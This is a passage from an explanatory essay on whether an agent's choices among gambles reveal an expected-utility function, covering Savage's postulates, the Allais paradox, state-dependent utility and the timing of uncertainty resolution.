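# Does choice under delayed resolution of uncertainty reveal an expected-utility maximiser?

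## What it means for choices to reveal a utility function

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices depend on what it believes and wants. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a single person. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number (its utility), weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers also use the theory to infer utilities and probabilities from choices. If they find utilities and probabilities that would have produced an agent's choices, they say that the choices reveal the agent's utility function.

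Whether an observer can infer a utility function from someone's choices between gambles depends partly on when that person learns the outcomes. People often have to act before they learn how a gamble has turned out, as when someone signs a lease before hearing whether they got a job. These decisions affect how attractive the gamble is, and the observer may not know about them.

The economist Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, describes decision theory as a "black box" science in which a researcher can see an agent's options and its choice, but not the process of choosing. Utilities and beliefs enter only as hypotheses that link the options to the choice.

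### Outcomes, states, acts and lotteries

The standard vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. An *outcome* is whatever finally happens to the agent and matters to it. A *state* is one complete way the world might turn out. The agent is unsure which state is the actual one and cannot influence it. An *act* is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. In Savage's example, which Machina reproduces, a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may have gone off.

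| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

The table doesn't include probabilities, but suppose the cook thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the egg is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl then gives a nine-in-ten chance of a six-egg omelette and a one-in-ten chance of no omelette. A probability distribution over outcomes, like this one, is a *lottery*. The cook has to supply the probabilities herself, unlike a roulette player, who is given them. Savage worked out when an observer can recover both an agent's probabilities and utilities from choices among acts. The rest of the theory is easier to explain with the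 probabilities given.

*Preference* here means a record of choice. An agent prefers P to Q if it would take P when it had to pick one of the two. An observer who sees only behaviour has only this record to go on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another, which explains the choice and so cannot be the same thing as the choice. The two senses differ on the axiom of completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options. An agent that has to choose always chooses something, so preferences in the choice sense are automatically complete. But a person may have no judgement about whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

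### From a ranking to a scale

Suppose an agent's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and also transitive, so that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Then an observer can number the options so that preferred options get higher numbers. These numbers are called *ordinal* utilities because they represent only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

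Ordinal utilities are enough for choices among sure things, but not for choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two fair coin tosses. One is between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the other is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the gambles.

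Ranking gambles by their averages therefore takes numbers that mean more. For a lottery P that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, outcome x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected-utility formula is

EU(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

An agent's choices have *expected-utility structure* if there is some function u for which the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of u. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities but need not be linear in money, which was its original attraction. In 1728 Nicholas Bernoulli described a game that pays $1 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third, and so on. Its expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay more than a modest sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli replied that a second thousand dollars may be worth less to someone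 than the first. Machina, in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, calculates that a person with $50,000 and a logarithmic utility function would value the game at about $9. That sum is the game's *certainty equivalent*, the sure gain that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble.

An observer can work out u from an agent's choices. Suppose the agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The observer offers it Bangkok for sure or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at 3/4, then setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives the lottery an expected utility of 3/4, so u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The observer could equally have set u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5. Then u(Bangkok) would be 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

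The 0 and the 1 were the only arbitrary choices. If u fits the agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because each lottery's expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b, which preserves the order. Any other change to u, such as a nonlinear rescaling, moves Bangkok away from the three-quarter mark and contradicts the choice already on record. Utility is therefore unique up to origin and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of utility differences are meaningful, but absolute levels and comparisons between different agents' units are not.

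The same idea gives a practical way to construct u for money. We set u($0) = 0 and u(M) = 1 for some large sum M, and ask a person for their certainty equivalent of an even chance of M or nothing. This sum, B, has utility 1/2. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of B or nothing, A, has utility 1/4, and the certainty equivalent of an even chance of M or B, C, has utility 3/4. Further questions fill in the curve. This procedure will produce a curve for almost anybody, whether or not they maximise expected utility. To check whether the curve fits, we can offer an even chance of A or C. Its certainty equivalent ought to be B, and if it is not, no function u fits all the answers.

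### The independence axiom and the probability triangle

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The first three are completeness, transitivity and continuity (if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B). The fourth, the *independence axiom*, is the substantial one. Under this axiom, if the agent prefers P to Q, then for any third lottery R and any probability α above zero, it prefers the mixture αP + (1−α)R to the mixture αQ + (1−α)R, and likewise for indifference. When all four conditions hold, u is unique up to origin and unit.

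Machina gives the usual argument for independence. A coin lands tails with probability 1−α, in which case you get R. If it lands heads, you get either P or Q, and you must choose which before the toss. Your choice only matters if the coin lands heads, and then you are in effect choosing between P and Q alone, so you should choose as you would if there were no coin. The argument assumes that nothing else you do depends on whether you already know how the coin landed.

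A diagram shows what the axiom requires. A lottery over three fixed outcomes, such as the three holidays, can be described by the chance of the worst (Amsterdam, on the horizontal axis) and the chance of the best (Cardiff, on the vertical axis). The remaining probability is the chance of Bangkok. Every lottery is a point in a triangle whose bottom-left corner is Bangkok for sure, top corner Cardiff for sure and right-hand corner Amsterdam for sure. Lotteries get better as you move up or to the left. The slanting lines inside the triangle are indifference curves, each joining lotteries that the agent finds equally good.

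```
 chance of
 Cardiff
    1 |\
      | \
      |  \
      | / \
      |/  /\
      |  /  \
      | /  / \
      |/  /  /\
    0 +--------
      0        1   chance of Amsterdam
```

Independence implies that these indifference curves are straight and parallel. If the agent is indifferent between P and Q, the axiom implies that every mixture of P and Q is exactly as good as Q, so the whole segment between them lies on one indifference curve. Mixing P and Q with another lottery R in the same proportion gives two new lotteries that are also equally good. The segment joining them is shorter than the segment from P to Q and parallel to it. Since R can be anywhere in the triangle, the curves have the same direction everywhere.

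If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes, setting expected utility equal to a constant and solving for the chance of the best outcome gives a line with slope (u₂ − u₁)/(u₃ − u₂), whatever the constant. For the holidaymaker above, the slope is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so the agent needs three more percentage points of Cardiff to accept one more of Amsterdam. (The sketch has slope 1, which would fit someone who puts Bangkok exactly halfway between the two.) The slope is a ratio of utility differences, so it does not depend on the choice of origin and unit. Since every indifference line has the same slope, one line is enough to predict every choice in the triangle.

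People often violate this strong prediction. The French economist Maurice Allais compared two choices. The first was between $1 million for sure and a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. In the triangle, the step from the safer to the riskier option has the same length and direction in both choices, so an agent with parallel lines must take the safer option twice or the riskier option twice, or be indifferent both times. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which 17 of the 29 subjects took the sure $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

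### Three claims in the word "reveal"

The claim that choices reveal a utility function may mean that the choices can be represented by one, meaning that the agent chooses as some expected-utility maximiser would. This is the weakest reading, and the only one that can be established by showing that the choices satisfy the axioms. Allais's pattern is evidence against it, at least if the people choosing care only about changes in wealth.

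Or they may mean that the data identify the function, so that only one fits, apart from a change of origin and unit. A few choices are not enough for this. An observer who has seen the agent choose Bangkok over an even chance of Cardiff, and a nine-in-ten chance of Cardiff over Bangkok, knows only that Bangkok's utility lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Even a complete record of choices among acts identifies u only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contains the general construction, which a coin can illustrate. We can redescribe an agent that thinks the coin is fair as one that gives heads a probability of only 1/4, but values anything it receives on heads twice as much and anything it receives on tails two thirds as much. The products of probability and utility are unchanged, so both descriptions predict the same choices.

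The most ambitious meaning is that the utility function in the representation actually drives the agent's choices. No representation theorem establishes this. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it is still a machine. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who, after a blow to the head, has Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own old preferences and acts on them. Applying the theorem to those preferences would still yield the beliefs and desires he has lost. Even in ordinary agents, quite different calculations can lead to the same choices. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* describes one that raises 10 to the power of each probability, raises each result to the power of the corresponding outcome's utility,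 and multiplies the results together, without ever taking an average. The product is 10 to the power of the expected utility, so it ranks the options in the same order as expected utility does.

Theorists disagree about whether it matters if a utility representation misses the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena on a par with electrons, so for them it matters whether the representation has found the right ones. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues for interpreting preferences behaviourally, even if the aim is to explain choices in everyday psychological terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* offer a reply to those who doubt that the representation captures real mental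 states: the best explanation of why someone chooses like an expected-utility maximiser is that the representation has uncovered their beliefs and desires. This seems fair when there is no known rival explanation, but it has much less force when another kind of agent would plausibly make the same choices.

### The same lottery, early and late

Nothing so far has mentioned time. A point in the triangle records how likely each outcome is and is silent on when the agent finds out. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a worker who may get a promotion, with a large pay rise some years from now. Put the chance at one half. If the uncertainty resolves *early*, the worker learns the result before deciding how much to spend this year:

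```
                 +-- 1/2 -- promoted ------ choose spending -- higher pay
learn result ----+
                 +-- 1/2 -- not promoted -- choose spending -- present pay
```

If it resolves *late*, the worker has to decide first:

```
                                     +-- 1/2 -- promoted ------ higher pay
choose spending ---- learn result ---+
                                     +-- 1/2 -- not promoted -- present pay
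```

Early and late news give the same lottery over future pay, but they are not equally good for the worker. A worker who learns early that they will be promoted can borrow against the rise, and one who learns that they won't be can spend less. A worker who hears late has to choose one level of spending for both cases, and a generous level risks debt and lean years later. Early resolution is never worse for planning, because a worker who hears early can ignore the news and spend what they would have spent anyway.

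*The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (Spence and Zeckhauser, 1972) examined how choices among lotteries change when an agent must make consumption decisions before the lotteries resolve. By the time *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (Bordley, 1988) appeared, it was known that a lottery's utility in this situation is not its expected utility. An agent can maximise expected utility over everything it cares about and still rank lotteries in a way that violates independence, because it must act before they resolve. This raises the question of how an observer who sees only the ranking can distinguish this agent from one that does not maximise expected utility at all.

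Savage argued that sufficiently orderly choices fix both probabilities and utilities. Defenders of probabilistic sophistication keep the probabilities but drop expected utility. Others attribute the problem to hidden actions, which are decisions the observer does not see, such as the worker's spending. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, allow an agent to care about when it receives news, even if it cannot use the information. A long line of argument holds that anyone whose choices are consistent over time must have preferences with an expected-utility structure; otherwise, they would accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards.

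## Savage: choices reveal both probabilities and utilities

Savage's theorem is the strongest case for the claim that choices reveal a utility function. The agent is given no probabilities, and the observer sees only how it ranks acts. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage proved that if the ranking meets seven conditions, the agent ranks acts by their expected utility. The ranking then determines a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its origin and unit.

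Savage wanted to infer beliefs from behaviour instead of asking about them. He imagines a person who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. We ask the person to pick one and offer a dollar if it turns out to be good. If they pick the brown egg, we infer that they think it is more likely to be good than the white one. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones afterwards, whatever happens, so the dollar is their only stake in whether the eggs are good.

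### The seven postulates

We write f ≽ g when the agent does not prefer act g to act f, f ≻ g when it prefers f, and f ~ g when it is indifferent. An *event* is a set of states. The act fBh has the outcomes of f on event B and the outcomes of h everywhere else, so xBy is a bet that yields x if B happens and y if it doesn't. A single letter x can also stand for the *constant act* that yields x in every state. An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event. "f ≽ g given B" means that fBh ≽ gBh for any h.

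| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent ranks all acts, and the ranking is transitive | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h |
| P2 | Where two acts agree, it does not matter what they agree on | fBh ≽ gBh if and only if fBh′ ≽ gBh′ |
| P3 | Learning that an event has happened does not change the order of outcomes | If B is not null: x ≽ y if and only if xBh ≽ yBh |
| P4 | The size of the prize does not affect which event the agent bets on | If x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′: xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′ |
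| P5 | The agent is not indifferent to everything | x ≻ y for some x and y |
| P6 | A change on a sufficiently unlikely event does not reverse a preference | If f ≻ g, then for any x some finite partition of the states has xEf ≻ g and f ≻ xEg for each of its events E |
| P7 | An act at least as good as everything another act might yield is at least as good as that act | If f ≽ g(s) given B for every s in B, then f ≽ g given B; likewise with ≼ |

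P2 expresses the *sure-thing principle*. Savage's example is a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. The principle plays the same role for acts as the independence axiom does for lotteries, and Allais's choices violate it as well. If we run his lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets, the safe and risky options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and in the same way in both choices. On the other 89 tickets, both options pay $1 million in one choice and nothing in the other. P2 implies that this shared payment doesn't affect which option people prefer, but for many people it does.

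P3 and P4 keep the agent's tastes separate from its beliefs. Savage tests P3 on someone going on a picnic who can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. They prefer the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. This seems to violate P3, but Savage replies that owning a racket is not really an outcome. The outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim. On P4, he thinks it would be unreasonable to switch a bet from one egg to the other because the prize had dropped from a dollar to a penny.

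P6 requires that if you prefer f to g, there is some event so improbable that you would still prefer f if choosing it meant your death in that event. A long enough run of heads might be such an event. The states must therefore be divisible into events as improbable as we like, so there must be infinitely many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes P5 and P6 as structural conditions, which an expected-utility maximiser need not satisfy. For example, an agent facing two states and three prizes can maximise expected utility and still fail P6.

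### From bets to probabilities, and from probabilities to utilities

The proof starts by defining likelihood through bets. An agent considers event A at least as likely as event B if it likes a bet on A at least as much as a bet on B for the same prize. P4 ensures that this ranking doesn't depend on the prize, and P1 puts all events in a single order. P2 makes the order behave like probability in that adding an event D to both A and B leaves their ranking unchanged, provided D overlaps neither. This is because an agent choosing between bets on "A or D" and "B or D" wins either way if D occurs. P3 ensures that no event ranks as less likely than an impossible one.

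We can turn the order into numbers by comparing events with coin tosses. Suppose the agent regards all 1,024 possible results of ten tosses as equally likely. Suppose also that it would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a set of 307 of these results, but would rather bet on a set of 308 than on rain. Its probability for rain then lies between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or between about 0.2998 and 0.3008. Using more tosses narrows the range.

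Without assuming that the agent knows of a fair coin, Savage uses P6 to divide the states into n nearly equally likely events, for any number n. "Nearly equally likely" means that no r of the events together are more likely than any r + 1. Let k be the largest number of these events that together are no more likely than B. The probability of B is the limit of k/n as n grows. Any probability function that fits the agent's bets must give B a probability between (k − 1)/n and (k + 2)/n. Only one function can fit, because the width of this interval, 3/n, shrinks to zero as n grows.

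The remaining task is to find the utilities. Savage shows that any event has a part with exactly half its probability, or a third, or any other fraction. For every lottery there is therefore an act that yields it. He also shows that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that yield the same lottery, so we can treat its ranking of acts as a ranking of lotteries. This ranking satisfies independence, largely because of P2, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then supplies the utility function. For acts with finitely many outcomes the result is

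f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(f yields x)·u(x) ≥ Σ P(g yields x)·u(x)

P7 extends it to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, derive the utilities more directly, using acts throughout instead of lotteries. They choose a very good outcome M and a very bad one m, and measure utilities as in the example of the three holidays, with events in place of stated chances. If the agent is indifferent between an outcome x and a bet that gives M on some event and m otherwise, then u(x) is the probability of that event. They then take an arbitrary act and replace its outcomes one at a time with such bets. By P2, each replacement leaves the agent indifferent. Suppose an act gives an outcome of utility 0.8 on an event of probability 0.5, and an outcome of utility 0.4 otherwise. After the replacements only M and m are left, and the chance of M is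 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This is the act's expected utility, so ranking acts by expected utility amounts to preferring a higher chance of M.

Abdellaoui and Wakker also replace P6 with two weaker conditions. The first rules out an infinite sequence of non-overlapping events that are all equally likely and not null. The second applies when an act f is worse than g but would be better than g if we improved its outcome throughout some event. There must then be a part of that event on which the same improvement makes f exactly as good as g. An agent can meet these conditions even if all its probabilities are ratios of whole numbers, which Savage's P6 does not allow. A finite set of equally likely states is enough if the agent cares about only two levels of outcome. With three or more levels, the events must still be endlessly divisible, so the six faces of a die would not be enough for three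 different prizes.

### What the observer has to see

The theorem starts from a complete ranking of all functions from states to outcomes, which Savage calls acts. Even in a small problem, most acts are not real options. Savage's omelette table has two states and six different outcomes, which makes 36 acts, and the cook can choose only three of them. One of the other 33 is the constant act that yields "five-egg omelette, one good egg lost" in both states. Nobody could offer the cook this act, because if the sixth egg is rotten, there is no good sixth egg to lose. But the theory requires constant acts, because Savage defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between the corresponding constant acts. With twenty states and ten outcomes there are 10²⁰ acts to rank, and P6 requires infinitely many states.

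A full ranking is hard to get even for options that are available. Savage describes a hot man who likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has chosen the swim, we can no longer find out whether he prefers the shower to the beer, because a choice between them now is a choice between "swim and shower" and "swim and beer". The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested having the man rank all three, knowing that we will draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. This works if he considers each possible draw separately, as the sure-thing principle recommends, so we can't use this method to check whether he follows the principle.

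None of this troubled Savage much, since he mainly wanted a standard for checking his own decisions, and for that he could ask himself what he would do if offered a given pair of acts. An observer who sees only behaviour cannot ask the agent such hypothetical questions. For that observer, the theorem describes what an ideal record of choices would reveal. It is harder to determine how much a finite record can reveal.

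### Different probabilities, same choices

Even with an ideal record of choices, Savage's postulates do not remove the ambiguity between probabilities and utilities that we saw when we redescribed a fair coin as a biased one. Suppose a traveller will spend all her money in Europe and values every euro equally. When she arrives, a dollar will buy either €0.75 or €1.50. She thinks the low rate has probability 2/3 and the high rate 1/3. We offer her bets on the exchange rate that pay in dollars, and we wrongly assume that a dollar is worth the same to her at either rate.

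| Bet | Pays at the low rate | Pays at the high rate | Expected dollars with probabilities (1/2, 1/2) | Expected euros with probabilities (2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | $20 | 50 | 50 |
| B | $40 | $50 | 45 | 45 |
| C | $48 | $48 | 48 | 48 |

She ranks the bets A, C, B, as would someone who cared about dollars and thought the two rates equally likely. The last two columns will agree for any bet we add. If u is the utility of the dollars, her utility is 3u/4 at the low rate and 3u/2 at the high rate. Multiplying by her probabilities gives 2/3 × 3u/4 = u/2 and 1/3 × 3u/2 = u/2, the same products as with probabilities of 1/2 and a utility of u. Her choices satisfy P1 to P5, and if we split each exchange rate into infinitely many finer states, they can also satisfy P6.

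More generally, if probabilities p(s) and a utility function u fit an agent's choices, we can replace p(s) with any other probabilities q(s) that are above zero wherever p(s) is, and multiply the utility of every outcome in state s by p(s)/q(s). Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so the new pair fits the same choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, concludes that the choices alone reveal very little about beliefs. They show that the agent gives every non-null event a probability above zero, but not that the agent considers one event more likely than another.

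Savage's uniqueness result is still correct if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, but P3 and P4 do not establish that assumption. They constrain the agent's preferences and guarantee that some utility function with this property fits them, but that function need not be the agent's own. Two observers could apply Savage's theorem to our traveller without error and infer different probabilities. One who treats "$100 whatever the rate" as a constant act infers 1/2 and 1/2, while one who treats "€100 whatever the rate" as constant infers 2/3 and 1/3. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made the same point in 1990 with dollars and yen.

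If we only want to predict which dollar bets she will take, it makes no difference which of these descriptions we use. It matters if we want her opinion about the exchange rate, perhaps because she is a currency expert. It also matters if we want her utility function, since we cannot tell how much a dollar at one rate is worth to her compared with a dollar at the other.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

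We could solve the problem with the traveller by counting in euros, but no such remedy is available in a case the economist Robert Aumann described to Savage. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987) concerns a Mr Smith, whose wife is gravely ill and needs a dangerous operation. We want to know how likely he thinks she is to survive, so we offer him bets on it. But money may not have the same value to him if she dies.

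Baccelli works out four versions of the case. In all of them, x dollars have a utility of x for Mr Smith if his wife lives.

| If she dies, he will be | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she dies | What the observer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 fails |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | P3 fails |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | All postulates hold; the observer infers a probability of 0 |
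| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | All postulates hold; the observer infers a probability of 1/3 |

The cautious husband's bets contradict each other. He can bet on his wife's death or on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 = 5 and the other bet has 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the improbable event. With a prize of $9, the figures are 1.5 and 0.9, so he bets on her death. The ascetic husband would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because he does not want to win money if she dies. In both versions, the observer can tell that something is wrong because the husband's choices violate a postulate.

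The choices of the devastated husband and the downhearted husband satisfy every postulate, so the observer gets no such warning and confidently infers the wrong probability. When Savage bet on eggs, he could remove the person's stake in them by promising two good eggs whatever happened, but nobody can make Mr Smith a similar promise.

Savage replied that he was willing to stretch the idea of an outcome. He could contemplate a case in which the lady dies, medically speaking, and is nonetheless restored to her husband in good health. This is consistent with how he treated the tennis racket. If "$100" is worth less to a widower, then "$100 with my wife alive" and "$100 as a widower" are different outcomes, and the theory requires Mr Smith to rank acts that yield either of them in any state. He might be able to do this in his imagination. The reply therefore saves the theorem, but an observer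 could not collect the data it needs, because Mr Smith would have to choose between a bet and having his wife alive after she has died.

### Three attempts to repair the theory

Jacques Drèze, who published the letters, proposed using the fact that people can often influence events. Suppose Mr Smith can pay for better nursing, and a coin toss will decide which of two bets on the operation he holds. He would rather see the coin land before he decides about the nursing, because he can then take the bet into account. Drèze's theory uses comparisons between draws before and after the agent acts as extra data to help separate what an event is worth to the agent from how likely the agent thinks it is. The method works only as far as the agent can influence the events, so if Mr Smith can do nothing for his wife, it cannot reveal his beliefs.

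Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested in 1983 that we ask the agent to rank acts under probabilities we stipulate. We might ask the traveller to suppose that the two exchange rates are equally likely, and then ask whether she would rather have an extra dollar at the low rate or at the high rate. She would choose the high rate, and further questions would show that a dollar is worth twice as much to her there. We know from her real bets that she is indifferent between getting an extra dollar at one rate and getting it at the other. She must therefore consider the low rate twice as likely, which gives the correct probabilities of 2/3 for the low rate and 1/3 for the high rate. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) contains a more general version, in which the agent has one ranking of acts and another of lotteries over state-prize pairs. The two rankings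 must agree within each state.

This works in theory, but the traveller does not believe the stipulated probabilities, and we cannot put her in a situation where they are true. She can only tell us what she thinks she would prefer, which is not a choice. Baccelli argues that every complete solution must go beyond choices in some such way.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, tries to avoid this by using only choices as evidence. In his theory the agent ranks plans, each of which specifies which action to take and which bet to hold after each piece of information it might receive. The actions affect the probabilities of what the agent bets on. Given certain axioms and Bayes' rule, the ranking of plans yields a unique prior probability. This requires a much richer set of choices than Savage's, made by an agent whose actions can change the odds. An observer who has only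 a ranking of ordinary acts cannot use any of these three methods.

### Small worlds and missing dates

Savage knew it was unrealistic to describe outcomes in full. Taken to its extreme, his theory would require each of us to choose a single plan for the rest of our life, taking account of everything that might happen. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that we could not even plan a picnic that way. In practice we consider a *small world*, which leaves out most distinctions. If we care only about the one brown egg in a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of our small world. In the world of the whole dozen, it corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians nevertheless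 treat the theory as the rational way to make choices in all circumstances.

A small world can mislead an observer even when the agent's choices satisfy all the postulates. The traveller's dollars are outcomes in a small world that leaves out what dollars will buy. In a larger world, "$80" is an act that yields €60 in some states and €120 in others. Savage recognised that a small world could yield different probabilities from the larger one. He called a small world that satisfies the postulates a *pseudo-microcosm*, and kept the name "microcosm" for those whose probabilities also match those of the larger world. We cannot tell from the agent's choices within the small world which kind we have. We could keep enlarging the small world to allow for changes in European prices, but the more detail we put into the outcomes, the fewer states they can occur in. Constant acts then become fictions,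 like the one in which Mrs Smith dies and is restored to her husband.

An agent's small world may also change. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, imagines a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island who has not thought of tsunamis. He extends Savage's theorem to agents whose awareness can change, using a separate ranking of acts for each way the agent might conceive of its situation. Under his axioms, the probabilities of events the agent already had in mind stay in the same proportions. If the planner first gives calm seas 0.75 and storms 0.25, then becomes aware of tsunamis and gives them 0.2, calm seas get 0.6 and storms 0.2. Savage's theorem covers the special case in which awareness never changes.

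Savage's framework also does not represent when the agent learns which state is actual. He says that the theory makes "no formal reference to time". He treats what we would normally call a series of decisions as a single choice of plan. For example, if breaking the egg into the bowl might spoil the omelette, the cook's options are acts like "break it into the bowl and, if that goes wrong, have toast".

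Suppose the worker waiting to hear about a promotion can spend either a lot or a little this year. Early news gives them four plans, while late news leaves only the two in which they spend the same amount whether or not they are promoted. Savage's framework can represent this as a difference in the available acts, as long as outcomes include spending as well as pay. But an act only assigns outcomes to states, so two plans with the same outcome in every state count as one act, even if the worker would hear months earlier under one of them. To represent someone who would pay to hear news they can't use, we have to include hearing it among the outcomes or use a theory with dated information.

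An observer who sees only the worker's pay sees a small world that leaves out spending. The worker may satisfy all of Savage's postulates in the larger world and still violate the sure-thing principle in the small one.

### Can we derive the states from choices too?

So far the observer has had to decide what the states and outcomes are. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) try to derive these from choices too. Their agent chooses among simple programs, such as "if the noon price is below $600, buy 100 shares, else buy none". The tests and actions come from ordinary language, and a program may contain other programs. Blume and colleagues prove that if the agent's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which it maximises expected utility. The main axiom is a *cancellation* condition.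 Suppose we pair off the programs in two lists, and for every combination of test results both lists give the same actions, the same number of times. Then the agent must not prefer every program on one list to its partner on the other.

The advantages of this approach are that the agent does not have to rank everything or see the world as the observer does. If an agent treats two descriptions of the same event differently, an experimenter who insists on their own list of states will call it irrational, but Blume and colleagues can often represent it as maximising expected utility over its own states.

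As a defence of revelation, though, the approach has a serious weakness, because the constructed states and outcomes are not unique. Blume and colleagues themselves cite a result by Grabiszewski (2016) about preferences over acts with finitely many states and outcomes. If such preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a monotonicity condition, we can always embed them in a larger problem, with different states, in which the agent maximises expected utility, even if they violate expected utility in the original problem. An observer who may choose the states freely will therefore find an expected-utility maximiser behind almost any orderly set of choices, and finding one is hardly evidence about the agent. The hypothesis becomes testable only when something other than the choices fixes the states and outcomes. By Machina's standard, a variable is observable only if independent observers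 agree on how to describe it. Two observers can agree that the traveller won $80, but they cannot tell from watching her bet whether $80 is the same outcome at both exchange rates.

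## Probabilistic sophistication: choices can reveal beliefs without expected utility

Savage's proof uses the sure-thing principle twice, first to get probabilities from bets and then to get utilities from probabilities. Many people violate the principle, but Machina and Schmeidler (1992) proved in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* that probabilities can be derived from choices without it. An agent's choices can determine a single probability for every event even if no utility function fits them.

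### What Allais's choices rule out

Suppose we draw one of a hundred numbered tickets to settle Allais's lotteries.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Several experimenters, Machina reports, have found that people most often choose A over B and D over C. If someone who makes these choices maximises expected utility and thinks the tickets are equally likely, we can cancel tickets 12 to 100, which add the same amount to both options in each pair. Choosing A over B then means that

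0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0)

Choosing D over C means the reverse, so no utility function can satisfy both. Changing the probabilities of the tickets doesn't change this, because tickets 12 to 100 still cancel out.

These choices do not suggest any confusion about the tickets, though. Imagine an agent that gives each ticket a probability of 1/100 and ranks lotteries by the following formula:

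V(P) = (chance of $1m) + 1.15 × (chance of $5m) + ½ × (chance of winning anything)²

V is 1.500 for A, 1.495 for B, 0.116 for C and 0.120 for D, so the agent chooses A and D. Because the last term is squared, raising the chance of winning something from 99% to 100% is worth more to this agent than raising it from 10% to 11%. The agent has ordinary beliefs about the tickets, and it always prefers a lottery that shifts probability from a worse prize to a better one. It fails to maximise expected utility only because its ranking of lotteries is not linear in the probabilities.

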